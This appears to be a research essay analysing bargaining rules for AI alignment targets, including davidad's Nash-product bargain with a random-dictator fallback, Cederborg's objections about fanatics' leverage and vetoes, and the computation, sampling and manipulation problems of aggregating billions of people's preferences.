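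Using averages is also hard to reconcile with another part of davidad's list. He warns against having an AI maximise the expected value of a future outcome, because in an uncertain world it can nearly always raise that value by gaining more power. He would cap the score instead, for example at a 98 per cent probability of success. The Nash product raises the same concern because it is built from expected scores. Designers could cap each person's score too, but then many policies might tie at the top, and the designers would need another way to choose among them.

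### When the test must hold in every model

An average requires probabilities, and davidad doesn't think people should trust a single set of them. In the Open Agency Architecture, the world model is really a large collection of models, which may disagree about how a policy would turn out. Suppose two models give these expected scores for the villager:

| Model | No AI | New policy |
|---|---|---|
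| Wet future | 8 | 7 |
| Dry future | 2 | 5 |

If the two futures are equally likely, the policy raises her average from 5 to 6 and passes. It also passes if we compare worst cases, because its worst is 5 and the baseline's is 2. It fails if it has to be at least as good as the baseline in every model, because she loses a point in the wet future. It also fails the strictest comparison, which requires its worst case (5) to match the baseline's best (8).

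davidad does not say which comparison he would use for the bargain. A summary in the comments on davidad's post describes a guarantee that holds with fairly high probability "across all of those models simultaneously". That points to the model-by-model test, which is demanding with many people and many models. Suppose a policy makes only one person in a million worse off under each of 100 models. It fails 8,300 people in each model, and up to 830,000 altogether if the models disagree about who they are.

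Human behaviour makes the test harder still. davidad wants the models to leave people's decisions very uncertain, so that the AI has no reason to steer them. But the villager's water also depends on what her neighbours do. If the models allow for a farmer who responds to the new timetable by drilling a deep well beside her spring, the policy may fail the test because of something that farmer would never do.

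A policy that can't pass the check isn't deployed. Replying to a commenter who doubted that the checking was feasible, davidad called that kind of failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI's power growing out of control. This is the right way for a safety check to fail, but if the check rejects every useful policy, people are left with the baseline and whatever dangers the AI was supposed to remove. It is probably more sensible to average over the models for small losses and reserve the strict test for grave harms, such as losing a home or a water supply.

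### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has used the same models. But the villager may trust her grandfather's stories about the river more than a hydrologist's forecast, and "by their own lights" suggests her beliefs should count. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what follows if a machine has to serve people with different beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30 points, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could split the cake and get 20 points each, or they could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Under the second policy, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points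 according to their own beliefs.

Both prefer the bet, so an efficient policy can't simply split the cake. Critch proves that no machine using fixed weights for the two of them can do as well for both. Under any efficient policy, the weight on each person's wishes changes over time in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predicted what the machine has observed:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to the observations so far

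Suppose the farms put the chance of a wet year at 80 per cent, the city puts it at 40 per cent, and they start with equal weights. After three wet years, the ratio of their weights is 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1. After ten wet years it is 1,024 to 1, and the reservoir is effectively run for the farms. The city agreed to this at the start because it expected dry years that would shift the weight in its favour.

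The theorem doesn't say what the starting weights should be, and Critch points out that a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also efficient. The Nash solution can supply the weights. Maximising the product of people's gains over the fallback gives the same result as maximising a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain at the Nash solution.

One objection is that the extra benefit exists only in people's expectations. Alice and Bob together expect 54 points from the bet, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40 to them combined. When the robot opens the door, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people support the same policy for reasons that can't all be right. Two traders may be entitled to make such a bet, but it's harder to accept when the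 stakes are a village's drinking water and the losers are people who never had access to a good forecast.

Critch's result also assumes that each party knows what the others believe and still doesn't want to change its mind. That is a strong assumption to make about billions of strangers. If the villager learned that the hydrologist had forty years of measurements, she might well revise her view of the river instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that parties could trade information before settling on a policy, but leaves the method for later work.

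Worst-case reasoning would remove the bets. If Alice and Bob both had to use a collection of models that included each other's beliefs, each one's worst case under the bet would be 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. Splitting the cake guarantees 20, so they would split it. davidad's list includes accepting "differing models" from all stakeholders, which suggests the opposite approach, but it doesn't specify whether each person's gains are judged by their own model or by the whole collection. For a bargain among billions, the shared collection seems safer, since people wouldn't lose out for being badly informed. If the designers do allow bets, short terms would limit the damage, because the parties could reset the weights at the next round.

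Either way, the calculation relies on honest answers, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. In the four-person example, suppose the organisers test each policy separately against the no-AI baseline. Person 1 could claim that B and C would leave him worse off. Only A would then qualify, and he would get 10 points instead of 7. If person 2 did the same and rejected everything except B, no policy would qualify and all four would get nothing.

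## When one person can block everyone, or gain by threatening harm

Thomas Cederborg has raised two objections to davidad's rules, one for each version of the random dictator. If the dictator can choose any policy, a few people who want others to suffer can extract large concessions. If the dictator can choose only policies that leave nobody worse off, two people with certain convictions can make such a policy impossible. Both objections start from sentiments like "heretics deserve eternal torture", which Cederborg says appear across many religions, continents and periods of history.

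### How a wish to hurt people becomes bargaining power

Cederborg first found the problem in another proposal. The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, mainly by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an AI that would act on the wishes most people would share if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. In the "parliamentary" version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle any vote. Yudkowsky borrowed this procedure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had designed it for a single person unsure which moral theory is right.

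Part of its appeal was that a small group could protect something it cared about deeply. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so a few strong objectors should be able to prevent it. But the procedure also rewards strong feelings of other kinds. Cederborg's argument runs roughly as follows:

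1. If the parties fail to agree, a lottery picks one person, and that person's favourite policy goes ahead.
2. A few people's favourite policy is to make others suffer, and they want this for its own sake.
3. A very capable AI could make people suffer far more than any human persecutor could.
4. Everyone else will therefore accept a bad agreement to avoid the lottery.
5. The worse the harm those few people want, the worse the agreement the others will accept.

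*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) gives the example of Bill, who believes that all other humans deserve to suffer. The worse the harm Bill wants, the larger the concession he can ask for in exchange for giving it up. He doesn't have to bluff, because the others know he really wants the harm.

Some of the victims may also turn against the others. In one of Cederborg's examples, half the heretics are willing to convert and half are not. The fanatics offer to spare the converts if they vote to hurt the rest. The converts accept, since this is the only sure way to protect themselves.

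Bostrom's original procedure has the same flaw in principle, but it hardly matters there, because someone torn between two moral theories is unlikely to believe in one that counts an outcome as good because it is bad according to the other. But in a population of billions, some people will certainly want others to suffer.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note on the same page, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added the note in 2023, and the page's last edit was on 19 August, the same month davidad proposed a random dictator for his own bargain. Cederborg says that nobody had noticed the flaw for over a decade, which he takes as evidence that such proposals are hard to analyse.

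### How much the fanatics could gain

In Yudkowsky's example, 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Score a future with nothing in it at 0, Heaven at 1 and Hell at −100. If everyone else would choose Heaven for all, the lottery is worth this much to an ordinary person:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

She would rather have a future worth nothing to her than face the lottery, so the fanatics could demand the entire future for themselves.

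More generally, if a share p of the population are fanatics and Hell is H times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery leaves an ordinary person worse off than Heaven would by p × (1 + H) times Heaven's value, or roughly the share of fanatics times the size of the harm. When p × (1 + H) reaches 1, the threat of the lottery cancels out everything good about the future. For that to happen, Hell has to be about a million times as bad as Heaven is good if one person in a million is a fanatic, and about 8.3 billion times as bad if there is a single fanatic among 8.3 billion people.

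This is the most that the fanatics could demand. The Nash solution might give them less, depending on what else they would accept. If Heaven and Hell are the only options, the result is a 1 per cent chance of Hell, and ordinary people bear all of the harm. A lower chance would leave the fanatics worse off than their fallback, and a higher one would leave everyone else worse off than theirs.

A third option might let the fanatics run the world as they like without torturing anyone. If they value this half as much as Hell, and everyone else values it at 0, then with Yudkowsky's figures the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 3 per cent chance of the fanatics' rule and otherwise Heaven. The fanatics get little of the benefit from avoiding Hell because they hold only 1 per cent of the seats, and so account for 1 per cent of the terms in the product. But if Hell is 5,000 times as bad as Heaven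 is good, their chance of ruling rises to about 52 per cent, and at 10,000 times their rule is certain.

A bargain with a seat for everyone would therefore resist small groups of fanatics better than Yudkowsky's note suggests, if the fanatics will settle for something milder. It would still fail if the possible harm is large enough. Cederborg expects the harm to be enormous, because an AI could design a punishment for each victim that is worse than anything the victim could imagine. One commenter replies that true fanatics are rare and that future minds, designed for well-being, might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. H would then be about 1, and if 1 per cent of the population were fanatics, everyone else would lose only 2 per cent of Heaven's value. But today's humans would be doing the bargaining, and many of them would refuse even a small risk of torture for any reward.

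Rescaling people's scores doesn't solve the problem, because the Nash solution ignores scale and H compares two scores from the same person.

Rescaling everyone's scores to the same statistical spread before adding them up can be even worse. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives one option the top score and all others the bottom score. If there are K options, this rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √K points above the rest. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2 points. With 3 × 10²⁰ options, Bob could outvote 8.3 billion such people. It is plausible that there would be that many, because the options include every possible design for a successor AI.

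A cap on how much harm counts would reduce the fanatics' leverage. If the organisers count nothing as worse than −1, fanatics who make up 1 per cent of the population can make the others give up only 2 per cent of Heaven's value. But the cap weakens the fanatics only by undercounting what their victims would suffer. The solver would score a ruined year and a lifetime of torture as equally bad, and might accept a real risk of torture because it counts as only a small loss.

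Removing the worst options, as davidad's clarification does, is safer because nobody can then win them in a lottery. A safety specification that forbids grave harm would remove many of the same options.

Replacing the lottery with ordinary majority rule would create a different danger. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the other 49 per cent suffer. Any rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a two-way vote would give them what they want. Cederborg points out that in ordinary politics such a majority would back down rather than risk a civil war. A majority with a powerful AI to carry out its policy would not face that risk.

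### How two people could rule out every policy

Cederborg replied that davidad's clarification takes Hell off the table along with everything else. He imagines Gregg and Jeff, who both think heretics must suffer but disagree about who the heretics are. Suppose each counts the other as one:

1. The organisers may use a policy only if nobody is worse off, by their own lights, than without a superintelligence.
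2. Gregg considers a powerful AI that spares heretics worse than no AI at all, and nothing could compensate him for it. Jeff feels the same.
3. Each of them would be worse off if the AI punished him.
4. Any policy must either punish Jeff, which makes Jeff worse off, or spare him, which makes Gregg worse off.

So no policy qualifies. One fanatic and one unwilling victim would be enough.

The logic is sound, so the objection depends on whether anyone really holds the second premise. In a population this large, somebody probably does. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding it, the chance that none of 8.3 billion people did would be about 1 in 4,000. (Whether a sample would find them is another matter.)

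In 2025 a commenter challenged the objection in an exchange with Cederborg about "Pareto PCEV", the parliamentary proposal with davidad's restriction added. The commenter began with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and they can make twenty more. The heretics want cake for themselves and don't want to be tortured. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and loses one for each that goes to a heretic. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and the heretics get one each, every heretic gains a point and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Everybody is better off, even though the fanatic resents the heretics' cakes. Fanatics and heretics already trade in real life, so the commenter expected an AI to find similar deals.

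Cederborg answered that some people would refuse any offer. His Bob (a different man from the one with the single favourite) thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much cake he gets. The commenter objected that heretics already go unpunished without an AI. Cederborg replied that Bob also cares who is in charge, and a world without an AI has no unethical AI in charge.

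The commenter then put the chance that views like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at 20 per cent, and suggested three ways out:

- There was a 20 per cent chance that such views would not survive the process of working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through.
- There was a 50 per cent chance that some improvements were compatible with Bob's views. For example, the delegates could create an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to, or many human-level AIs, none of which decided the fate of the world.
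- There was an 80 per cent chance that delegates who knew everything and had unlimited time to think would find some ingenious solution.

The commenter warned that none of these figures was very stable or precise. If the three ways out were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. The commenter's overall figure was 20 per cent, presumably because they thought the failures were correlated.

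Cederborg had an answer to each. Reflection would have to change the mind of every person like Bob, and Bob's view is simple enough to be stable. He condemns an AI that spares heretics whatever good it does, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever good he does later. Bob would see creating an AI that cannot punish as refusing to punish, and releasing many weaker AIs also decides the fate of the world. The delegates' ingenuity would not help, because they have to choose from the permitted policies and there are none. If they could bend the rules to add some, the fanatics' delegates could do the same, and the heretics would lose their protection.

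The commenter came to accept the argument and suggested a new baseline, a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob couldn't then object to the AI's existence, because it would exist either way. Cederborg imagined a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI is in charge if it never acts, so for him the harm begins when it does something. The commenter found this Bob less convincing and thought the new baseline was an improvement. It probably is, since fewer people would share the second Bob's view, but under a strict unanimity rule, one person who holds that view can still block everyone else.

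The reply about reflection is even weaker when applied to davidad's own proposal, because the Open Agency Architecture would record the wishes people express in dialogue. An hour of conversation with an elicitor may not change a fanatic's views.

The veto doesn't require hostility. Cederborg gives the example of two men, Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Long ago, builders used the stones of an old temple to make a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must use the stones to do it, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Almost nobody else would mind if either temple were rebuilt, but the same stones can't be used for both, so any AI would be unacceptable to at least one of the two men.

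### Whether a water supply escapes the problem

Most public policy would fail a strict Pareto test. Cederborg imagines an economist who calls his reform a Pareto improvement and is then told that it would make life better for heretics, which some people would hate. The economist would probably reply that economic policy doesn't exist to satisfy such people, and he can say this because they have no veto.

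For a narrow task such as running a reservoir, the fanatics' leverage is fairly small. The worst anyone could do with the sluices is flood the lower town or cut off its water, and the safety specification would forbid both. Suppose the worst timetable it still allows is twice as bad for a household as the best one is good. If 1 per cent of residents are spiteful enough to choose that timetable, the lottery's expected value to everyone else is about 3 per cent lower than the best timetable's value.

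Bob would probably not object to the reservoir controller either. He thinks the duty to punish falls on an AI with enormous power, and this one only opens and closes gates. A smaller population is also less likely to include someone with an unbending view. If one person in a billion holds such a view, the chance that a region of a million includes at least one is about 1 in 1,000.

More ordinary grudges could still lead to a veto. If one person in a million would rather have no scheme than one that helps the family across the valley, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the region contains at least one such person. Two congregations might also make incompatible claims on the same sacred spring. A narrow task makes a veto less likely, but the organisers would still need a way to deal with one.

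Problem 13 is about ending the danger from badly built AI everywhere, and Bob would surely say that a plan on that scale decides the fate of the world. Dividing the work among thousands of narrow controllers wouldn't reassure him if a single global policy authorised them all.

### Ways to relax unanimity

Every repair takes the veto away from somebody.

| Repair | What it protects | Whom it silences |
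|---|---|---|
| Drop outliers | The people who remain in the bargain | People with unusual convictions |
| Allow a small share of losers | Gains for the great majority | Small groups, such as one village |
| Ignore hostile preferences | The targets of open malice | Spiteful people, and rivals who look spiteful |
| Let people influence which preferences about them count | Each person, from other people's unwelcome plans for them | People whose strongest wishes concern others |
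| Bargain in two stages | A tolerable life for each participant | In the first stage, people who care how others live |

In a 2021 discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thought that dropping outliers might be necessary if everyone on Earth took part in the bargaining. Another participant agreed but could see no principled rule for choosing whom to drop. If Bob wants Dave, a heretic, to be punished, the organisers can restore agreement by dropping either Bob, who insists on the punishment, or Dave, who refuses to accept it. Most people would drop Bob, but they would be relying on a moral judgement that the bargaining rule doesn't contain.

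Removing the wrong person from the bargaining could be disastrous. Suppose the only people with seats are Bob, who regards half of humanity as heretics, and an altruist, who wants people's lives to go well on average. Both could gain from a policy that makes life terrible for the heretics and wonderful for everyone else. Anyone who loses a seat would therefore still need the safety specification to protect them.

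The organisers could instead *tolerate a small share of losers*. This avoids having to judge anyone's motives, but 1 per cent of the world is 83 million people, about the population of Germany. Even a limit of one in 100,000 would allow 83,000 losers, who could include everyone in several valleys. A limit on numbers alone would also count Gregg, who is offended, the same as a villager who has lost her river. The organisers would need a second limit on how much any one person can lose, judged by something like health, income or access to water. That would rule out the villager's loss but still allow Gregg's, though he might fairly complain that his faith matters more to him than his income.

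*Ignoring hostile preferences* is an old idea in philosophy. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguishing a person's preferences about their own goods and opportunities from "external" preferences about what other people get. If officials count both, he argued, some people's interests count twice, because their neighbours' wishes are added to their own. If a city resident who never visits the fishing village wants it to keep its river, Harsanyi would count her wish because it is kind, but Dworkin would exclude it because it concerns what other people get.

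A utility function shows how much someone values an outcome, but not why. If a fisherman scores a policy highly because it halves his rival's catch, he may hate the rival or may just want more fish for himself. Whoever elicits his utility function would have to ask him, and he would have good reason to say he just wants more fish, even if he hates the rival.

The commenter in the 2025 exchange proposed a version of Harsanyi's filter under which people could object to Dave cracking his knuckles but not to Dave being happy. If someone simply enjoyed the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show him a convincing illusion. Cederborg replied that many fanatics want the punishment to be real, so an illusion wouldn't satisfy them. Some might also demand a specific treatment for heretics without mentioning suffering, or object only to an unethical AI being in charge. The filter would miss Intef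 and Ahmose, since neither wishes anybody harm.

Cederborg's own rule gives each person a say over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In one version, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if he would approve of counting it. Everyone can have this protection at once, so it doesn't give anybody special treatment. Cederborg considers it necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and admits that many borderline cases would be hard to classify.

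Persecutors often claim to be concerned for their victims. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. If the exception for well-being covers him, the rule fails in the case that inspired it. Requiring Steve's approval for everything would be safer, but it would ignore some kind wishes he never hears about. Many wishes are also about several things at once. When the city asks the farms to use less water, it isn't clear whether the preference is about the farmers or the river.

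Individual control can also conflict with efficiency, as Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of a racy novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it and be shocked, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it. Cederborg's rule might let them agree that the prude will read it instead, since each can approve of the other's preference about him.

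Cederborg also makes the much stronger claim that an AI that does what a group wants, without giving individuals this kind of influence, would be worse than extinction in expectation for almost anyone. This goes too far. Steve has reason to worry if he has no control over the AI's goals for him, but it doesn't follow that the AI will probably aim to hurt him. The claim also doesn't apply well to davidad's clarified rule, which lets Steve block any policy that leaves him worse off than he would be without the AI, though the rule creates a problem by letting Bob block policies too.

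In *Kosoy's two-stage bargain*, the first stage removes people's interest in each other's experiences. Write xᵢ for person i's own experiences, x′ for everyone else's, and y for everything that nobody can observe directly. The solver replaces each person's utility function uᵢ with

the highest value of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

In other words, it scores each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as person i would like them. Suppose Gregg scores his own comfort from 0 to 10 and adds 20 points if Jeff suffers. Before the adjustment, he prefers a comfort of 3 with Jeff in pain (23 points) to a comfort of 10 with Jeff happy (10 points). The adjustment gives both outcomes the 20 points, so they score 23 and 30. Gregg then prefers the greater comfort and has nothing to gain from hurting Jeff.

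The fallback for this stage is that everyone dies, assuming that people who fail to build a safe AI will eventually get a deadly one. In the second stage, the solver goes back to people's real utility functions and uses the first result as the new fallback, so Jeff can't end up with less than he got in the first stage. Gregg can refuse further changes, but he can't undo the first result by comparing it with a world without AI.

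This repair is the most thoroughly worked out, but it has gaps. One participant pointed out that Gregg might want to experience a perfect simulation of Jeff's suffering, which would count as Gregg's own experience. Kosoy hoped that a more advanced theory could exclude such cases. People who would sincerely prefer everyone to die could still prevent agreement, so she was willing to ignore more of their preferences. The first stage also leaves out kindness, so a mother who would give up half her comfort for her daughter bargains as if her daughter already had everything she could want.

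In davidad's bargain, people could also lie to the solver about which outcomes are worse for them than the fallback. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to bargain for them, so that nobody would gain from lying to their own lawyer. But the lawyers could still lie to the solver in the same way. If enough of them did, no agreement would be possible and everyone would die.

The most useful part of Kosoy's idea for davidad's bargain is that a veto doesn't have to cover everything a person cares about. The organisers could measure each person's gains and losses only by what happens in that person's own life, as that person judges it. People's wishes about the rest of the world could then help to choose among the policies that no one vetoes. Gregg, Intef and Ahmose would still have a say, but none of them could stop everyone else. The villager could still block a policy that takes away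 her river, because she lives beside it. It's harder to decide whether her brother could block it too, since he moved to the city twenty years ago but wants to be buried by the river.

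## Computing the result for billions, or for fewer people who stand in for them

Once the organisers have every person's score for every policy and have settled who can veto what, a modest data centre could compute the Nash solution for a list of 1,000 policies in an afternoon. Getting the scores right is far harder, and most ways of saving effort weaken the promise that nobody loses.

### A sum instead of a product

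If 8.3 billion people each gained 2 points, the product of their gains would have 2.5 billion digits. Taking logarithms avoids this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and whatever maximises one maximises the other. Write xₖ for the probability that a lottery gives to policy k, and gᵢₖ for person i's gain over the fallback under that policy. The solver then maximises

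the sum, over every person i, of log(x₁gᵢ₁ + x₂gᵢ₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀gᵢ₁₀₀₀)

This function is *concave*, which means that the total for a blend of two lotteries is never lower than the average of their totals. It is shaped like a hill with one peak, so a computer that keeps making small improvements will reach the highest total.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale solved a closely related problem about horse betting in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (1959). They showed that the final odds at a racetrack come from maximising the sum of the logarithms of bettors' expected winnings, weighted by the money each bettor brings. Economists now use the same formula to find prices at which a market clears. In the bargain, everyone has to live with the same policy, whereas each buyer in a market gets different goods, but standard methods work for both.

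At four bytes per score, 1,000 policies and 8.3 billion people take up about 33 terabytes. A hundred servers could hold that in memory, and if each read 100 gigabytes a second, they would read every score in just over three seconds. A thousand rounds of improvement would take less than an hour. The random dictator fallback also takes little computation, because the solver only has to count how many people favour each policy, not simulate 8.3 billion separate dictatorships.

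A list of 1,000 policies leaves out nearly everything an AI could do. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) works with all possible policies at once, describing each by how often it takes each action in each state of the world. A person's expected score is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so any local optimum is still the best one overall. The paper's own method avoids comparing people's scales by measuring what share of all policies a person likes less than a given one. The difficulty is the number of states. A water system with fifty gates, each open or shut, has more than a quadrillion states, even if the model leaves out rain.

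### Predicting what happens to each person

Each of the 8.3 trillion scores in the 33 terabytes is partly a prediction. The villager can say how she feels about a dry river, but the world model has to estimate the chance that a policy would dry it up, and the verifier has to prove how far off that estimate could be.

One simulated run of the world covers everybody, which reduces the number of runs needed. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy's risk of harming the villager is below Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000, the organisers need about 30,000 runs in which the AI does her no harm. To be equally confident about all 8.3 billion people at once, they need about 260,000 runs in which each person is unharmed, less than nine times as many. Testing 1,000 policies would still take 260 million simulations of the whole planet. Each would have to be detailed enough to include one shepherd's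 spring, which is too small to appear in a model that divides the Earth into squares ten kilometres wide.

The errors in the predictions also have to be smaller than the gains. If the modellers can place the villager's score only to within half a point, and they expect her to gain 0.3, they can't tell whether she gains or loses. Errors like this may largely cancel in a sum over billions of people, but the error in her own score remains. To be cautious, the modellers could have the solver use the lowest gain in each person's range, but then anyone whose life is hard to predict would block the policy.

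The verifier could prove one result for everyone in the same position, such as all the households that drink from one aquifer. For a physical limit like clean water, that might reduce billions of proofs to thousands. It works less well for scores, because neighbours who share a well can want different things.

### When it pays to lie

All of this assumes people answer honestly. Suppose half of humanity scores policy A at 1 and policy B at 0, the other half does the reverse, and everyone scores a compromise, C, at 0.7. With honest answers, the Nash solution is C.

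Ann prefers A. She tells the elicitor that C is worth less to her than it really is, hoping to move the result towards A. Whether this works depends on the fallback.

| Fallback | Who understates C | Chance of A / B / C | True score, A's side | True score, B's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 to everyone | Nobody | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Worth 0 to everyone | Ann, who says 0.4 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
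| Worth 0 to everyone | 10% of humanity, all on A's side, who say 0 | 21 / 0 / 79% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Worth 0 to everyone | 10% of humanity on each side, who say 0 | 35 / 35 / 30% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random dictator | Ann, who says 0.4 | 17 / 0 / 83% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Random dictator | Ann and one person on B's side, who say 0.4 | 50 / 50 / 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the fallback is worth 0 to everyone, one person among 8.3 billion has almost no influence on the result. Even if Ann says that C is worthless, the solver gives A only about a 4 in 10 billion chance.

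With the random dictator as the fallback, Ann alone can change the outcome for everyone. The lottery gives her an even chance of A, so her fallback is 0.5. By claiming that C is worth only 0.4, she makes it look worse than no agreement, so the solver adds a chance of A until Ann's reported average reaches 0.5. This helps everyone on A's side and hurts everyone on B's side. davidad's restriction to Pareto improvements doesn't prevent this, because all three policies are at least as good for everyone as a world without the AI, which both sides score at 0.

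Her lie is also risky. If even one person on B's side lies in the same way, no lottery that includes C satisfies them both, and a coin toss decides between A and B. Two people could therefore deprive everyone else of the compromise. To gain from lying, Ann has to know roughly how other people will answer and be fairly sure that nobody on B's side is doing the same.

The random dictator is a surprising weak point, because drawing a dictator by lot is the standard example of a procedure that rewards honesty. Your answer matters only if the lottery picks you, and then you get whatever you named, so you may as well name your real favourite. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Allan Gibbard considered schemes that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a lottery. He proved that if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and the scheme never picks an option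 when everyone prefers another, it must be a lottery over dictators. Aanund Hylland later found a similar result for numerical scores.

davidad uses the lottery only as a fallback, though, and the answers that set it also feed into the Nash calculation, so Gibbard's protection is lost.

A fixed fallback seems safer for a very large bargain because it removes Ann's trick. It doesn't stop people from vetoing a policy by pretending to lose from it, or from lying in organised groups. A tenth of humanity is 830 million people, and they would need a government, a church or a party to tell them what to say. But if a company's software answered on their behalf, the company could change all their answers with one update.

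### What a random sample misses

For choosing between policies, a random sample can nearly stand in for everyone, which would avoid most of the work. If people's log gains have a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 10,000 estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.01, or about 1 per cent of the typical gain. If 1,000 policies are compared, a few of the estimates will be off by 0.03 or more. Hardly anyone would care about an error of that size, and a careful survey of 10,000 people is cheap enough to repeat.

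But the sample is nearly useless for finding people who lose. A group that makes up one-millionth of humanity has about 8,300 members. A sample of 10,000 people misses all of them 99 per cent of the time. A sample of a million still misses them 37 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent takes a sample of about three million. Even if the sample includes a few of them, an analyst may well mistake them for outliers.

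Under Nash's rule, if one person gains nothing from a policy, the sum of the logarithms of everyone's gains is minus infinity, and the solver has to reject the policy. A sample that leaves her out can still have a high average, so the solver could accept the same policy.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare victims. If a policy would lower the water table in certain valleys, the world model should show this, and interviewers could go there first. The organisers could also use a sample to choose a policy, publish it, and hear objections before it starts, as a planning office does with a new road. People who would lose their homes are usually easier to find once they know about it. Publishing the policy would reveal losses that people can foresee, provided the news reaches them. The organisers could then promise only that they had looked hard for anyone who would lose, which is weaker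 than promising that nobody will.

### Blocs and their weights

Letting groups bargain as single parties also shrinks the calculation. Suppose four people divide one unit of water and get nothing if they fail to agree. If each has a seat, each gets a quarter. If three of them form a bloc with one seat, Nash's rule gives half the water to the fourth person and half to the bloc, so each bloc member gets a sixth.

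Grouping people changes the result even if nobody's wishes change. With one seat per country, a citizen of Tuvalu would have over 100,000 times as much weight as a citizen of India.

The usual fix is to raise each bloc's gain to the power of its membership. In the water example, the solver then maximises x³ × (1 − x), where x is the bloc's share. The solution is x = 3/4, which again gives everyone a quarter of the water. Countries could bargain in the same way, with their populations as exponents.

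This works only if a bloc's members want the same thing. If two of the three farmers want the water in May and the third needs it in July, a bloc that decides by majority will ask for May with the weight of three people, so the third farmer's own weight counts against him.

To match what three separate seats would produce, a fairer bloc's delegate would have to multiply the members' gains instead of averaging them. Suppose one policy gives the three members gains of 6, 6 and 0, and another gives them 3.5 each. A delegate who maximises the average gain picks the first policy, which averages 4 but leaves the third member with nothing. Multiplying rules that policy out because its product is zero. But the delegate needs every member's scores to do this, so the bloc removes almost none of the interviewing.

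Equal weights for people and equal weights for countries are both defensible, and no calculation can show which to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns how AI models should handle disagreement among their users, makes the same point about aggregation rules in general. It recommends that researchers state which views a safety limit excludes, who set the limit, and whether it burdens some populations more than others. Anyone who assigns weights to blocs should publish the same information about those weights.

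### How much a minority should be able to block

ARIA funds Markus Brill's team to study how to combine people's safety preferences. Before turning to the bargain, the team has started with which options a society should accept at all, leaving the final choice among them for later (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). Each person scores every option and states which ones are acceptable. A rule then rejects an option on one of three grounds: too few people accept it, it treats some minority too harshly, or everyone accepts something else.

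Their rule for minorities builds on work by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the other options. Larger groups need a smaller share. Suppose the villagers and their neighbours make up 25 of a valley's 100 residents, and there are ten possible timetables for the reservoir. They can block a timetable if they all prefer more than 75 per cent of the ten timetables to it. If they all rank the timetables in the same order, they can block the two they like least.

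By itself, this allows options that almost nobody likes, because the people who dislike them may not agree on anything better. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that divides the group's size by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the whole population. If the other 75 residents all accept a timetable, the group's strength is 25/75 and it can block its three worst timetables. If only 50 accept it, the group's strength is 25/50 and it can block its four worst. The rule always removes an option that fewer than half of all residents accept.

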